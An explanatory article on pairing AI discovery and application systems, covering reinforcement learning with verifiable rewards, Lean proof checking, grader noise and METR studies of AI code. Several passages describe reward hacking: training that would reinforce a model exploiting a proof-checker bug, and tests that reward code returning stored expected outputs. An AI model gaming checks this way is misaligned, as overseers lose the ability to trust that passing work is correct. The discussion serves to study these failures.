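# Pairing AI systems for basic research with separate AI systems that find applications

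## The proposal and the ideas it rests on

Pairing a discovery system with an application system is a proposed way to divide scientific research between artificial intelligence (AI) systems. Developers would optimise the discovery system to find out new things, whether or not they have a practical use. The application system would take the results and look for practical uses. The handover is what the first system passes to the second, such as a theorem, a material, a biological mechanism or a dataset. The arrangement can also include a return signal, which is information about which results proved useful. This signal influences what the discovery system works on next or how developers train it.

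```
discovery system  -->  handover  -->  application system
       ^                                      |
       |                                      |
       +------  return signal (optional)  ----+
```

The history of radio illustrates the purpose of the split. In the mid-nineteenth century, physicists described electricity and magnetism with a collection of separate laws. James Clerk Maxwell replaced them with four equations, which implied the existence of waves that nobody had yet detected. Those waves later became the basis of radio. Djajadikerta (2026) uses this history in *Designing AI for Disruptive Science* to argue that a system trained on electromagnetic measurements might have predicted them perfectly but would never have found radio. In the proposed arrangement, the discovery system would do Maxwell's work and pass the equations to the application system, which would have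 to notice that such waves can carry messages.

Djajadikerta's reading of history also supports having a return signal. In that reading, new scientific frameworks tend to win general acceptance only after they become useful for something new. If so, usefulness is evidence about the quality of a discovery, and a discovery system without a return signal would lack that evidence.

### Basic research, applied research and development

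The names of the two jobs come from research statistics. The OECD's *Frascati Manual 2015* (2015), the guide statisticians use to measure research spending across countries, divides research and development into three types. Basic research is experimental or theoretical work done mainly to learn what underlies the things people observe, "without any particular application or use in view". Applied research also seeks new knowledge, but for a specific practical aim. Experimental development draws on research and practical experience to create or improve products or processes, and also adds to knowledge.

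These definitions depend on the researcher's purpose. Measuring how a crystal conducts heat is basic research if the physicist wants to understand the crystal, and applied research if she wants a better way to cool a chip. A computer program has no purpose in quite that sense, so for a discovery system, "no use in view" has to mean something an outsider could inspect, namely that neither its instructions nor its training score contains a measure of usefulness.

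The OECD also distinguishes pure basic research, which advances knowledge without seeking economic or social benefits, from oriented basic research, which is expected to produce a broad base of knowledge for solving present or future problems. Its example of oriented research is work toward energy saving in general, with no specific use planned. A discovery system without a return signal would do pure basic research. If news of useful results shaped its training, its work would move toward oriented research, and a strong enough signal would turn it into applied research.

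The OECD says applied research aims either to find new ways of reaching an objective set in advance or "to determine possible uses for the findings of basic research". The second aim is almost exactly the application system's job. In companies, the move from basic to applied research is often marked by a new project to explore promising results from a basic research programme. Such a project is a handover between people, and it works only if the results are in a form that others can use. The OECD counts an activity as research and development only if the resulting knowledge is transferable or reproducible and does not stay in the researchers' minds.

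Like people, AI models can have knowledge that doesn't get passed on. Djajadikerta describes a model that researchers trained on ten million simulated solar systems. It predicted orbits with high accuracy, but it did so using a patchwork of statistical regularities and had formed no representation of gravity. An application system could have used the model's predictions, but it could not have learned a law of gravity from the model.

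The OECD does not treat the three types as a sequence, either. Experimental development can inform basic research, and basic research can lead directly to a product. The proposal's return signal lets work on applications inform basic research, but it conveys less than the exchange of people, instruments and problems in an ordinary laboratory.

### How a language model learns from a score

Most candidates for either role run on a large language model, a neural network trained on very large amounts of text to predict what comes next. *Advancing the Scientific Method with Large Language Models* (Zhang, Khan and colleagues, 2025) describes how such a model generates text. The model computes a probability for each possible next token (a word or a piece of one) given the text so far, and the program draws a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. With access to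 outside tools, such as a literature search or laboratory equipment, the model becomes the core of an agent that can plan and carry out a series of actions. Reinforcement learning changes the probabilities. If the task is to prove a theorem, for example, the model might produce sixteen attempts. A verifier, which can be a program, a laboratory test or another model, gives each attempt a reward, perhaps 1 for a valid proof and 0 for anything else. The training algorithm then adjusts the network's internal numbers to make the choices in the high-scoring attempts more likely, and the process repeats with new attempts.

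Nobody has to show the model a correct answer at any point in this cycle, so everything depends on the score. The economist Tom Cunningham argues in *Knowledge-Creating LLMs* (2026) that models that train against the real world in this way can extend what people know, whereas models that learn from human judgement can answer questions up to the limit of human expertise but rarely beyond it.

A task is verifiable if a computer can check attempts at it automatically, quickly and with few errors. One example is speeding up a kernel, a small program that runs on a graphics chip. A test confirms that the output is still right, and the running time gives the score. Cunningham quotes a result from the AI company Anthropic, whose model Claude Opus 4.6 reached a best speed-up of 427 times on a task of this sort.

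*RLVR might be disproportionately bad at science*, an essay on Dwarkesh Patel's website about reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), discusses the choice between two theories of the planets in 1543. The task was ill-defined, meaning that it had no agreed, quick test of success. Copernicus's sun-centred model was less accurate than Ptolemy's earth-centred one and no simpler, so a reward for accuracy on the data of 1543 would have favoured Ptolemy's. Astronomers did not measure stellar parallax, the small shift in a star's apparent position as the earth moves round the sun, until 1838.

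The distinction between basic and applied research is separate from the distinction between ill-defined and verifiable work. For example, a computer can check a proof in pure mathematics, which is basic research. Finding out whether a drug helps patients is applied work, but it can take years of trials. Both systems in the proposal would therefore face some work that can be checked quickly and some that cannot.

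### Earlier versions of the split

The closest precedent for the proposal concerns AI research itself. Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, describes advanced AI as a large collection of specialised services instead of one general agent. Drexler separates basic AI research, which produces algorithms, training methods and components, from application development, which combines them into systems for particular tasks. Each stage has its own measure of performance. Developers also see how new components perform in applications, which helps to train the research systems or allocate resources among them.

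Drexler gives several reasons for the separation. A translation service doesn't need the machinery for developing AI. A central development process can use far more computation than any single task would justify, and can learn from many deployed systems at once. Stable products with a specific purpose are also well suited to testing before release. Finally, Drexler argues that the separation helps with safety. The outputs of basic research need not affect the world directly, so he thinks this research can run fast while people set its goals and monitor it from outside. This would let people be more closely involved in the applications, which do have direct effects.

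All four parts of the present proposal have a counterpart here, but the discovery side is much easier to score than science in general. Drexler's basic research is aimed at better AI, and a developer can test a new training method by training a system with it. Much of this research would be oriented basic research or applied research by the OECD's definitions. For biomedicine, Drexler describes many different systems instead of a pair, and they divide up the experiments, modelling and project management under human oversight.

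Developers have since begun relying on foundation models, which Zhang and colleagues describe as models trained once on broad data and then adapted to many tasks. This makes it less clear what counts as a separate system, because a discovery system and an application system could start as copies of one foundation model and differ only in their later training, or only in their instructions. Drexler's case for separation is strongest where the two differ in training, because each can then have its own score.

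Cunningham arrives at a similar division from economics. On this view, many practical problems reduce to a small number of deep ones; for instance, a huge range of scheduling and planning problems are versions of the same constraint-satisfaction problem. Solving a user's problem then means matching it to a deep problem and making progress on that deep problem. Cunningham expects AI companies to spend enormous amounts of computation on the deep problems and to offer the matching as a cheap service. However, Cunningham's matching starts from a user who already has a problem, while the proposal's application system starts from a result and has to find a problem to apply it to. Cunningham calls the claim that there are only a few dozen deep problems a "galaxy-brain theory", and the formal economic model is still a sketch.

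Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, separate understanding from acting. Their "Scientist AI" consists of a world model, which generates theories to explain data, and an inference machine, which answers questions and attaches probabilities to the answers. It pursues no goals in the world. Human scientists could consult it, and it could also serve as a guardrail that estimates the harm in an action that another AI proposes. The plan is motivated by safety and includes no application system, but it offers the present proposal a different way to train the discovery system. Bengio and colleagues argue that probabilistic predictions can guide the design of experiments, so that discovery needs no reinforcement learning agents. The system would be trained to estimate the probability of an explanation given the data. This problem has a single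 best solution, and more computing power should bring the system closer to it. However, training that rewards accuracy about the data does not obviously reward asking questions that nobody had thought to ask.

Other divisions of AI for science have similar names but are based on different distinctions. Du's *The Scientist and the Simulator* sorts AI by type of model. The "scientists" are language models that read the literature, form hypotheses and design experiments. The "simulators" are specialised models, such as AlphaFold2, which predicts protein structure, and they learn the behaviour of one physical domain directly from data. Du argues that reasoning is enough in fields with strong theory, which biology mostly lacks. Either type of model could do basic research or find applications. For example, a language model can work on number theory, and a weather simulator can produce a forecast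 that is useful the same day.

FutureHouse's *What is an AI Scientist?* divides the work into four layers. A human chooses the "Quest" at the top, an AI Scientist below forms hypotheses and runs experiments, and the lower two layers are assistants for particular workflows and tools. One sample quest is to figure out how the human brain works, and another is to gain the ability to deliver any gene to any cell in the body. The first is basic research and the second is applied, but the same AI Scientist layer serves both, and only the human's choice of quest determines which kind of research it does.

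Working systems mostly divide research by step. *Kosmos* (2025) presents a system from Edison Scientific in which a data analysis agent and a literature search agent share a structured world model during runs of up to 12 hours. Of the seven discoveries the paper highlights, three reproduced findings that the system had not accessed during its run, and four were new contributions. The shared world model lets specialised agents hand work to each other, although both agents work toward the same discovery. *Quo Vadis?* (2026) describes much the same pattern in multi-agent systems generally, in which agents propose, criticise and refine ideas under human supervision. *A Survey of AI Scientists* (2025) classifies whole systems by breadth, as general or specific to a field such as chemistry.

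No published study appears to have tested the full pairing, and the existing evidence concerns only its parts. A full test would need to compare a pair of systems, one trained for discovery without regard to use and the other looking for uses of its results, with a single system that did both jobs on the same computing budget.

### Three conditions

The proposal depends on three conditions, and any one of them could fail while the others held.

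1. Developers can train a system for discovery without a use in view. Usefulness, for all its delays, is one way to tell a valuable result from a trivial one. Without it the training needs some other score, or a different kind of objective such as the one that Bengio and colleagues suggest. If dependable scores exist only for verifiable tasks, the discovery system will cover only the verifiable part of basic research.

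2. A second system can get from a result to a use, and have the use checked. A result from basic research arrives with no label to say what it is good for. A language model can list fifty possible uses for a new crystal in a minute, and the list is worth little until someone, or some automatic test, finds out which of them work.

3. Separating the jobs beats giving both to one system. A pair can give each job its own score, so that training for usefulness does not crowd out discovery. A single system keeps everything it learned on the way to a result, including the failed attempts and the odd measurements that never made it into the handover, and some of that may be what points to a use.

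## Why proof checkers and unit tests make training easier

A discovery system is easiest to train on work that a program can grade. Mathematics and software supply most of that work. Mathematicians can write proofs in Lean, a formal language whose proof checker accepts a proof only if every step follows. Programmers write unit tests, which run a piece of code on chosen inputs and compare the output with the right answer. Both checks run without a person, so a developer can use them to grade millions of attempts.

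### One training step

Suppose a model is learning to prove theorems. It receives one statement and writes eight attempts at a proof, which differ because the program draws each token at random from the model's probabilities. Lean passes two of them. Those two get a reward of 1 and the other six get 0. In group relative policy optimisation, a widely used algorithm that the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in 2024, the next step is to compare each reward with the rest of its group:

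```
                  reward - mean reward of the group
advantage  =  ------------------------------------------------
              standard deviation of the rewards in the group
```

The mean is 2/8 = 0.25. The standard deviation, which measures how spread out the rewards are, is √(0.25 × 0.75) = 0.433. A pass therefore has an advantage of (1 − 0.25)/0.433 = +1.73, and a failure has (0 − 0.25)/0.433 = −0.58. The algorithm then adjusts the network to make the token choices in the two valid proofs more likely and those in the six failures less likely, with stronger adjustments for advantages further from zero.

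The formula compares attempts at the same problem, so the value it gives each attempt depends on how hard the problem is for the model. A rare success therefore changes the model much more than a routine one. If one attempt in eight passes, it gets +2.65. If seven pass, each gets only +0.38, and the one failure gets −2.65.

If all eight attempts fail, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group. This is common on hard problems. A model that proves a theorem once in a hundred attempts will fail all eight attempts in 92% of groups. Developers can use bigger groups or start with easier problems that lead up to the hard ones, but an automatic check alone doesn't help with problems the model never solves, which at first include most open research problems.

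The score is also coarse, because every token in an attempt gets the same advantage. If a proof has nineteen sound steps and one false one, the algorithm makes all twenty less likely. Sound steps appear more often in passing attempts than in failing ones, so these mistakes average out over many groups. That takes many attempts, which is why it matters so much that each check takes little compute.

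### Why a proof checker rarely makes mistakes

A formal proof spells out every step down to the foundations of mathematics and the rules of logic. Lean does this with type theory, which *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) traces back to Bertrand Russell's work of 1903. The statement of a theorem is a type, and a proof is an object of that type. Checking a proof is a more elaborate version of the routine programming check that a function meant to return a whole number does return one.

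Lean checks proofs with a small program called the kernel. People and models can use any software to find a proof, because only the kernel has to be correct. They can also build on Mathlib, Lean's shared library, which has nearly 300,000 theorems and 2.5 million lines of code, according to Hales. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) reports that one recent checker can verify the whole library in about 100 seconds.

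According to *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026), this design produced very few serious bugs for many years. But in July 2026, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted disproof of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem about repeatedly halving even numbers and replacing each odd number N with 3N + 1. The disproof was invalid, but Lean accepted it. *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026) traces the error to a missing check in the kernel. A separately written checker, nanoda, also accepted the disproof because the week-old version in use had an unrelated bug. Lean's developers had a fix ready an hour after they received a short version of the exploit.

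Paulson (2026), in *Why is it all in the kernel?*, saw the episode as a reason to doubt second checkers and knew of no case where one had caught an error that a kernel had missed. Two days later, de Moura replied that the false disproof had required a different bug in each of two programs. An OpenAI researcher had also used a cybersecurity AI to look for more mistakes in the kernel, and nanoda caught every one the AI found. That is good evidence for second checkers, although these bugs came from a deliberate search and not from a false proof that somebody had believed.

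Lean has since added con-leche, a checker that comes with a proof of its own consistency. Anthropic's Claude wrote the checker and the proof under Breitner's supervision. The proof rules out programming mistakes in the checking algorithm, but it assumes that ordinary set theory is consistent, and it doesn't cover the compiler that turns the checker into a running program. De Moura therefore recommends a second version in another programming language.

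These precautions matter more in training than in ordinary mathematics. Breitner had not seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean unless someone asked it to. But reinforcement learning rewards any attempt that passes, so if a model found an exploit by chance, training would make it more likely to use that exploit again.

A more ordinary source of error is the statement being proved. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog by mathematicians who use Lean, gives a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right but is false. The theorem concerns positive whole numbers, but Lean's natural numbers include zero, so 0³ + 0³ = 0³ is a counterexample. Lean would never accept a proof of this statement. If a mistake instead made a hard theorem trivially true, the system being trained would be rewarded for a trivial proof.

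### Five properties of tasks that are easy to train on

In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, the AI researcher Jason Wei lists five properties he considers important for training. Lean has several of them. The table applies all five to a Lean proof, a unit test and a new scientific theory.

| Property | Lean proof | Unit test | New scientific theory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objective truth: everyone agrees what a good solution is | Yes, once people agree that the formal statement is the right one | Yes for the output, but programmers disagree about what makes good code | Often not when the theory first appears |
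| Fast to verify: seconds per solution | Usually, though the largest proofs take hours | Usually | No, it can take decades or longer |
| Scalable: many solutions at once | Yes, with more computers | Yes, with more computers | Only as far as instruments, laboratories and people allow |
| Low noise: the check closely tracks quality | Yes for validity | Partly, with errors in both directions | No, early data can favour the worse theory |
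| Continuous reward: solutions can be ranked | No, a proof passes or fails | Partly, by the share of tests passed or the running time | Partly, by the accuracy of predictions |

The theory does badly on almost every row, as Copernicus's theory did in 1543. Wei gives the example of a diet of bison and broccoli, which takes a second to propose and years to test.

Lean is weakest in the last row. A pass-or-fail reward doesn't distinguish a near miss from a hopeless attempt, so a group of eight failures provides no training signal even if one of them was a single step short. Wei suggests averaging pass-or-fail results over many problems, which gives a smoother measure of the model but doesn't help with a theorem the model never proves.

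Wei sums up the argument as a "verifier's law": the ease of training AI on a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is, and AI will solve every task that is solvable and easy to verify. The evidence is that AI has solved most benchmarks so far, and most benchmarks are easy to verify. But Wei also points out that benchmarks without the first four properties would struggle to become popular. Few of the benchmarks could therefore have provided evidence against the law, so it is better treated as a rule of thumb than as a measured relationship.

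A useful corollary of the law is that people can make a task more verifiable by doing some of the work in advance. An answer key does this for a mathematics competition, a good set of test cases does it for a programming problem, and Mathlib does it for research mathematics. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) describes a project that added a formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis to Mathlib. When a proof arrived in 2026, the statement was already in the library, so nobody could adjust it to fit the proof.

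Unit tests are prepared less carefully. Many come from SWE-bench, a benchmark that gives a model a reported problem from a real software project and runs tests that the model can't see. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* lists tests so specific that they could reject correct fixes, and others that could fail because of the operating system. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* explains that programmers had often written these tests to confirm one particular change, not to define what any correct solution must do.

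### Noise matters most when good attempts are rare

A grader's errors do more harm on hard tasks than on easy ones. Suppose 50 of 1,000 attempts at a hard task are good, and the grader passes 90% of the good attempts and 20% of the bad ones. It will pass 45 good attempts and 190 bad ones, so only 19% of its passes are good. The same grader would look reliable on an easy task where half of the attempts were good, because 82% of its passes would be good.

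This grader would pass about two attempts in a group of eight on average, as in the worked example. If it passed exactly two, each of those two would get an advantage of +1.73, and the algorithm would reinforce a bad attempt about four times out of five.

False passes cause nearly all of the trouble. If the grader passed every good attempt, the share of its passes that were good would rise only from 19% to 21%. If it passed 1% of the bad attempts instead of 20%, the share would rise to 83%. Lean's main advantage as a source of reward is a false-pass rate so close to zero that a proof the model finds once in ten thousand attempts still gives a clear signal. Using a language model as the grader does not guarantee such a low rate.

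Training can still work when errors in the reward are random. In the example, a good attempt has a 90% chance of a reward and a bad one has a 20% chance, so the average update still favors good attempts, and more attempts make the difference clearer. Consistent errors are worse. If a set of tests always passes code that returns stored copies of the expected outputs without computing anything, such code reliably earns a reward, and the model learns to write more of it.

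### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

Automatic checks have let people trust mathematics at a scale no human referee could handle. Hales compares two projects that turned existing proofs into formal ones. Formalizing the proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to stack spheres, took people about 20 work-years and 500,000 lines. In September 2026 Anthropic announced a 13-million-line formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that its AI had written in 11 days. Xena's *FLT* (2026) identifies the underlying argument as one that mathematicians had written up in 1995.

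In 1859 Bernhard Riemann conjectured that all the non-trivial zeros of the zeta function lie on a single line, which would set tight limits on how irregularly the prime numbers can be spaced. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge released a proof of this conjecture, the Riemann hypothesis, found with Claude. It consisted of 17 million lines of Lean in 175,187 files, with a second result that extends the hypothesis to a wider family of functions.

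The Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof the next day. The Lean community blog's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) gives four reasons. Experts had already vetted the formal statement in Mathlib. Dozens of people had compiled the code without errors. Two independent tools had confirmed that the theorem Alpöge proved was exactly Mathlib's statement. Finally, several checkers, including con-leche, written in different programming languages, had accepted an exported copy of the proof, so any malicious code in the original files could not affect the checkers.

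*Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) describes a separate check on computers at the University of Waterloo. All the files compiled, the theorems depended only on Lean's three standard axioms, and the checker nanoda found no errors in the 1,484,729 declarations behind them. On 25 November Luke Sernau, with Claude and colleagues at Anthropic, posted a version of about 76,000 lines, which passed six checkers in a five-hour run.

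Understanding the proof has taken longer. Rubinstein is also writing a guide to it in ordinary mathematical language, with help from three AI systems. The draft of 22 November ran to 265 pages. It reduced the hypothesis to thirteen intermediate claims and proved none of them outright, although the Lean version proves everything. In the proposed pairing, a theorem can therefore be ready for handover before anyone can explain it. An application system could rely on the result at once, but would find it harder to reuse the method, which in mathematics is often more valuable.

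### Checks in training and checks on a finished result

The checks on Alpöge's proof came after the work was done. They show that the theorem is true, but they are not evidence about how Anthropic trained Claude. The same checker can be used both to verify finished proofs and to train a model, but the two uses have different requirements.

Training runs the check on every attempt, so the check has to be fast and use little computing power. Nobody could spend five hours on each of a million proofs. An occasional random error is tolerable, since other attempts will outweigh it. One error is enough to ruin a finished result, but checking that result happens only a few times, so it can be slow and use far more computing power. When Anthropic asked Xena's author to look at the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, the author's computer ran out of memory, and compiling the code took a borrowed machine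 with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

A final check should also include something the model had no chance to optimise against. For Lean, this can mean extra checkers and an expert who reads the statement. For software, it can mean new tests or a person who reads the code.

The check also has to cover the right claim. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, some of them with Lean code. Of the 290 results that had code, Xena counts about 38 in which the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI never claimed that it did, but a reader who knew only that a paper came with Lean code could easily assume so. One of these papers is about Lech's conjecture, a problem in algebra that had been open since 1960, and its Lean code covers only a corollary.

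A related problem is that an AI translating a written proof into Lean may change the argument until Lean accepts it. *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) argues that this happened with OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, and that the Lean proof does not correspond to the written one. Such a mismatch doesn't count against the theorem that Lean checked, but it means the written proof needs its own check. A handover that contained both proofs would need to label them separately.

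Lean can check whether a proof is correct, but not whether the theorem was worth proving. A model could write a million true statements about sums of particular numbers, prove them all and collect the full reward. People chose the Riemann hypothesis as a problem long before any model worked on it, but a discovery system would have to choose many of its own questions, and a proof checker can't score those choices.

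### Code that passes its tests and still isn't good enough

The clearest measurements of the gap between passing a check and doing good work come from software. In August 2025 METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, gave an agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet 18 issues from two large open-source projects. The issues had taken the projects' developers an average of 1.3 hours each. The agent passed the developers' tests on 38% of them (±19 percentage points). METR's staff then reviewed 15 of its solutions by hand and judged that none was ready to be added to the projects' code without changes.

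That result is less damning than it sounds, because only four of the 15 solutions had passed the tests. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, and one still got the core function wrong. METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to repair a passing solution, about a third of the time the original work took. So the agent's work was useful, but less useful than the test score implied.

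A larger study, METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main*, followed in March 2026. Four maintainers, the people who decide what goes into a project, reviewed 296 AI-written solutions from five models and 47 human solutions that the projects had accepted years before. They didn't know whether a person or an AI had written each one. They approved only 68% of the human solutions, so METR adjusted the AI scores for the maintainers' strictness. Even after this adjustment, the maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI solutions that passed the tests. Some had poor style, but others broke the program elsewhere or failed to fix the reported problem.

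The tests rarely rejected valid solutions. For 27 issues, maintainers reviewed solutions that had failed the tests, and they found a valid solution to only one issue. As a check for mergeable code, these tests therefore resemble the noisy grader in the earlier example, with many false passes and few false failures.

METR does not conclude that the models could not write acceptable code, because each had only one try, whereas a human developer would normally revise after a review. The newest models in the study, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, are well behind those of late 2026. METR found some sign that maintainers' approval was rising more slowly than test scores, but that trend largely disappeared when METR counted only the best model at each date.

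More recent evidence is mostly anecdotal. De Icaza (2026), in *What Maintaining SwiftTerm Taught Me About AI Contributions*, reports that AI-written fixes went from plainly wrong or superficial to roughly right over the past year. Lamb (2026), in *Reviewing the AI PR Deluge, Late 2026*, still sees many AI-written changes that work as code but address the wrong problem, address a problem no user has, or treat a symptom and leave the cause. Lamb helps run a database project whose queue of proposed changes grew from about 300 in the summer to 500 by mid-October. Many of these changes probably came from a short prompt. Both accounts can be true, because the code may have improved faster than the choice of what to fix, which unit tests don't measure.

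METR's tests of November 2026 also suggest this. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models were still weaker at tasks that need judgement than at coding.

### Whether training adds abilities or sharpens old ones

Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning with automatic checks gives a model new abilities or only makes it more reliable at tasks it could already do. The usual experiment gives the original and trained models many attempts at each problem and counts the problem as solved if any attempt is right. If training only improved reliability, the trained model would solve more problems when each model had one attempt, but the original model would catch up as the number of attempts grew.

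Wu and colleagues found roughly this pattern in *The Invisible Leash* (2025). Compared with the original models, their trained models did better on a single attempt, but over large numbers of attempts they lost more correct answers than they gained. They argue that this training mostly shifts probability among solutions a model can already produce. The formula for the advantage supports part of their case, because an attempt that never occurs can't get a reward. But a language model gives almost every sequence of tokens some probability, however small, so the practical limit is the number of attempts a developer can run.

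Other experiments found larger gains. In *ProRL* (2025), Liu and colleagues trained a small model for longer than usual on a wide mix of tasks, and it solved some problems that the original model failed no matter how many attempts it had. Later that year, in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, Yuan and colleagues taught a model some simple operations on text, then trained it with reinforcement learning on combinations of two. The model then handled longer combinations that it had not seen in training.

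The line between the two positions may not be sharp. Suppose a proof takes 20 steps and a model gets each one right half the time, so it completes about one proof in a million. If practice on shorter problems raises its success on each step to 90%, it will complete about one in eight. The model could already do each step some of the time, so in one sense training only sharpened abilities it already had, but it can now prove a theorem that it would almost never have proved before.

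The loss of variety that Wu and colleagues measured is the more worrying finding for a discovery system. A pass-or-fail reward gives two valid proofs the same score even if one uses a familiar method and the other a new one. The reward does not encourage unusual attempts, and a model that stops making them may become better at known kinds of problems but less likely to solve unfamiliar ones.

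## Why basic research is hard to score

Besides proving theorems, a discovery system would have to propose theories and choose questions. A new theory has to be judged against an old one, and the observations needed to tell them apart may not exist yet. Nobody has an answer key for which questions are worth pursuing, either.

### What astronomers could check in 1543

Dwarkesh Patel's essay *RLVR might be disproportionately bad at science* uses the history of science to argue that theories differ from coding and mathematics, where Patel agrees that tasks are verifiable and reinforcement learning works very well. The essay replies to people who expect AI to be unusually good at science because they consider science verifiable too.

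A better theory can make worse predictions. Ptolemy's earth-centred model used an equant, an off-centre point from which a planet appears to move at a steady rate. This imitated the effect of an elliptical orbit quite well. Copernicus dropped the equant on philosophical grounds but then had to add small extra circles to make up for the loss, so his sun-centred model was neither more accurate nor simpler than Ptolemy's. Its main idea proved useful in the seventeenth century, when Kepler replaced the circles with ellipses and Newton explained the ellipses by gravity.

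Planets sometimes seem to reverse direction in the sky. This follows naturally from Copernicus's model, in which the earth moves, whereas Ptolemy had to build the reversals into his. Copernicus's model also implied that Venus goes through a full set of phases, which Galileo observed in 1610. But Tycho Brahe's model, in which the planets circle the sun and the sun circles the earth, had the same two consequences, so a reward for correct predictions could not have separated it from Copernicus's.

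Stellar parallax could show whether the earth moves around the sun, but it took a very long time to detect. When Aristarchus put the sun at the centre in the third century BC, his critics objected that the stars showed no parallax. The stars are too far away for the naked eye to see the shift, which Friedrich Bessel first measured in 1838. Good evidence came somewhat sooner than Patel suggests, because James Bradley discovered another effect of the earth's motion on starlight in the 1720s. But that was still nearly two centuries after Copernicus, and most astronomers had made up their minds by then. Patel takes this as a sign that scientists rely on judgement that nobody knows how to turn into a reward.

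The same research strategy can succeed once and fail the next time. In the 1840s, Uranus was straying from the path that Newton's laws predicted. Urbain Le Verrier assumed that an unknown planet was pulling on it and calculated where that planet should be, and in 1846 astronomers found Neptune almost exactly there. Mercury's elliptical orbit was also turning by 43 arcseconds per century (about a hundredth of a degree) more than the known planets could explain, so astronomers looked for another planet, Vulcan, inside Mercury's orbit. Vulcan doesn't exist, and Einstein's general relativity explained the extra turning in 1915.

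Newton's followers had no obvious point at which to give up on Vulcan. The planet might have been too small for existing telescopes to detect, or dust might have hidden it, and confirming either idea would have been a major success. Patel concludes that people can rarely tell in advance which research programmes will predict new phenomena and which will only produce excuses for failed predictions.

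For this reason Patel thinks science needs researchers who are unreasonably stubborn. In 1815 William Prout proposed that the atomic weights of all elements are whole numbers. But chlorine's weight was measured at 35.5, and better measurements gave 35.46, which looked even worse. About a century later, scientists found that an element can be a mixture of isotopes, which are chemically alike but differ in weight. Roughly three quarters of chlorine atoms have a weight near 35, and the rest are near 37. A society of AI scientists would need some members that stick with an idea like Prout's through decades of bad results, but a reward based on current data would train them to drop it.

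These cases are a strong argument against a single automatic score for theories, but they leave out a lot of science. Le Verrier's prediction could be tested quickly and clearly, so a developer could reward a system for predictions of that kind, though the decision about when to abandon the strategy can't be scored quickly. Patel also chose some of the hardest theory changes in history, and much basic research consists of smaller steps. Human scientists never had a reliable score either, and a model might learn some of their judgement from their writing without any reward for choosing the right theory.

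### Better predictions in the old categories

Djajadikerta worries instead about data. Most machine-learning systems learn by reducing their prediction errors on a dataset whose inputs and labels people chose in advance. This makes the systems good at prediction but ties them to the concepts already in the data.

Djajadikerta gives the example of cholera in London in 1849. The physician William Farr believed that bad air caused the disease, and he found that deaths fell steadily with height above the Thames. The pattern was real, but it arose because low-lying districts were closer to the contaminated river. An AI trained on Farr's records might have predicted the next outbreak very well without coming up with the idea of a microorganism in the water. Djajadikerta fears "hypernormal science", in which predictions keep improving while researchers become less able to ask new kinds of question.

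The cholera example is less convincing than it appears, because no person could have derived a microorganism from Farr's tables either. John Snow linked cholera to water by finding out which company supplied each house, and Louis Pasteur and Robert Koch worked with microscopes. A discovery system that could request new measurements would not be limited to the old categories, but it would need some reason to request a measurement that nobody had thought of.

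Djajadikerta's other example, the model that predicted orbits without learning gravity, is a fairer test because the data contained everything the model needed. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa, Chang and colleagues trained a model with 109 million parameters (the network's adjustable numbers) on ten million simulated solar systems, each with up to ten planets. The model received the planets' positions at regular intervals and learned to predict the next ones. On new solar systems, its predictions had an R² above 0.9999, where 1 is perfect.

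The researchers then trained the model a little further to output the gravitational force on a planet. A model that already organised orbits by mass and distance should have needed only a few examples. But when it was given 1% of the true forces in our solar system, it predicted the others badly. In a larger test with 10,000 solar systems, the researchers used symbolic regression, which searches for a formula that fits a set of numbers, to find the law behind the model's answers. Five samples produced five different laws, all wrong, including one that was the cosine of a cosine of a single mass. The same procedure found Newton's law every time when applied to the answers of a simple method that had access to the true masses, positions and velocities.

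Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced part of this failure to the format of the data. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins, and the model never fully learned which bins were next to each other. Liu and colleagues used continuous coordinates instead, on a simpler set of orbits, and varied how many past positions they gave the model. With 100 positions, they could read the dimensions of the ellipse from its internal activity almost perfectly, so the model seemed to be fitting an ellipse to the orbit, as Kepler did. When they gave it only two, they could read off the gravitational force, which Newton used to explain orbits.

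An ordinary network can form the right concept, but the Kepler-like version made better predictions. A developer who picked the more accurate model would have discarded the one that had found the force. Much the same problem arose in 1543. The researchers also had help that a discovery system would lack. They knew to look for a force, and they limited the model to two positions because they knew that Newton's laws need no more. Even with that help, the model did not output a law that anyone could pass on.

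### The study of 41 million papers

Djajadikerta sees an early sign of hypernormal science in Hao, Xu and colleagues' *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (2024). They examined 41,298,433 papers from 1980 to 2025 in biology, medicine, chemistry, physics, materials science and geology. Using a language model on the titles and abstracts, they identified 310,957 papers, or 0.75%, that used AI. Scientists who used AI published 3.02 times as many papers per year as those who didn't, and received 4.84 times as many citations.

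The researchers measured breadth by turning each paper into a point in a mathematical space where papers on similar topics lie close together. Batches of AI papers covered 4.63% less of this space than batches of other papers. Papers that cited the same AI paper cited each other 22% less often than papers that cited the same non-AI paper, which suggests that many people were working on a popular result without building on one another's work. Data availability seemed to strongly influence which topics scientists used AI to study.

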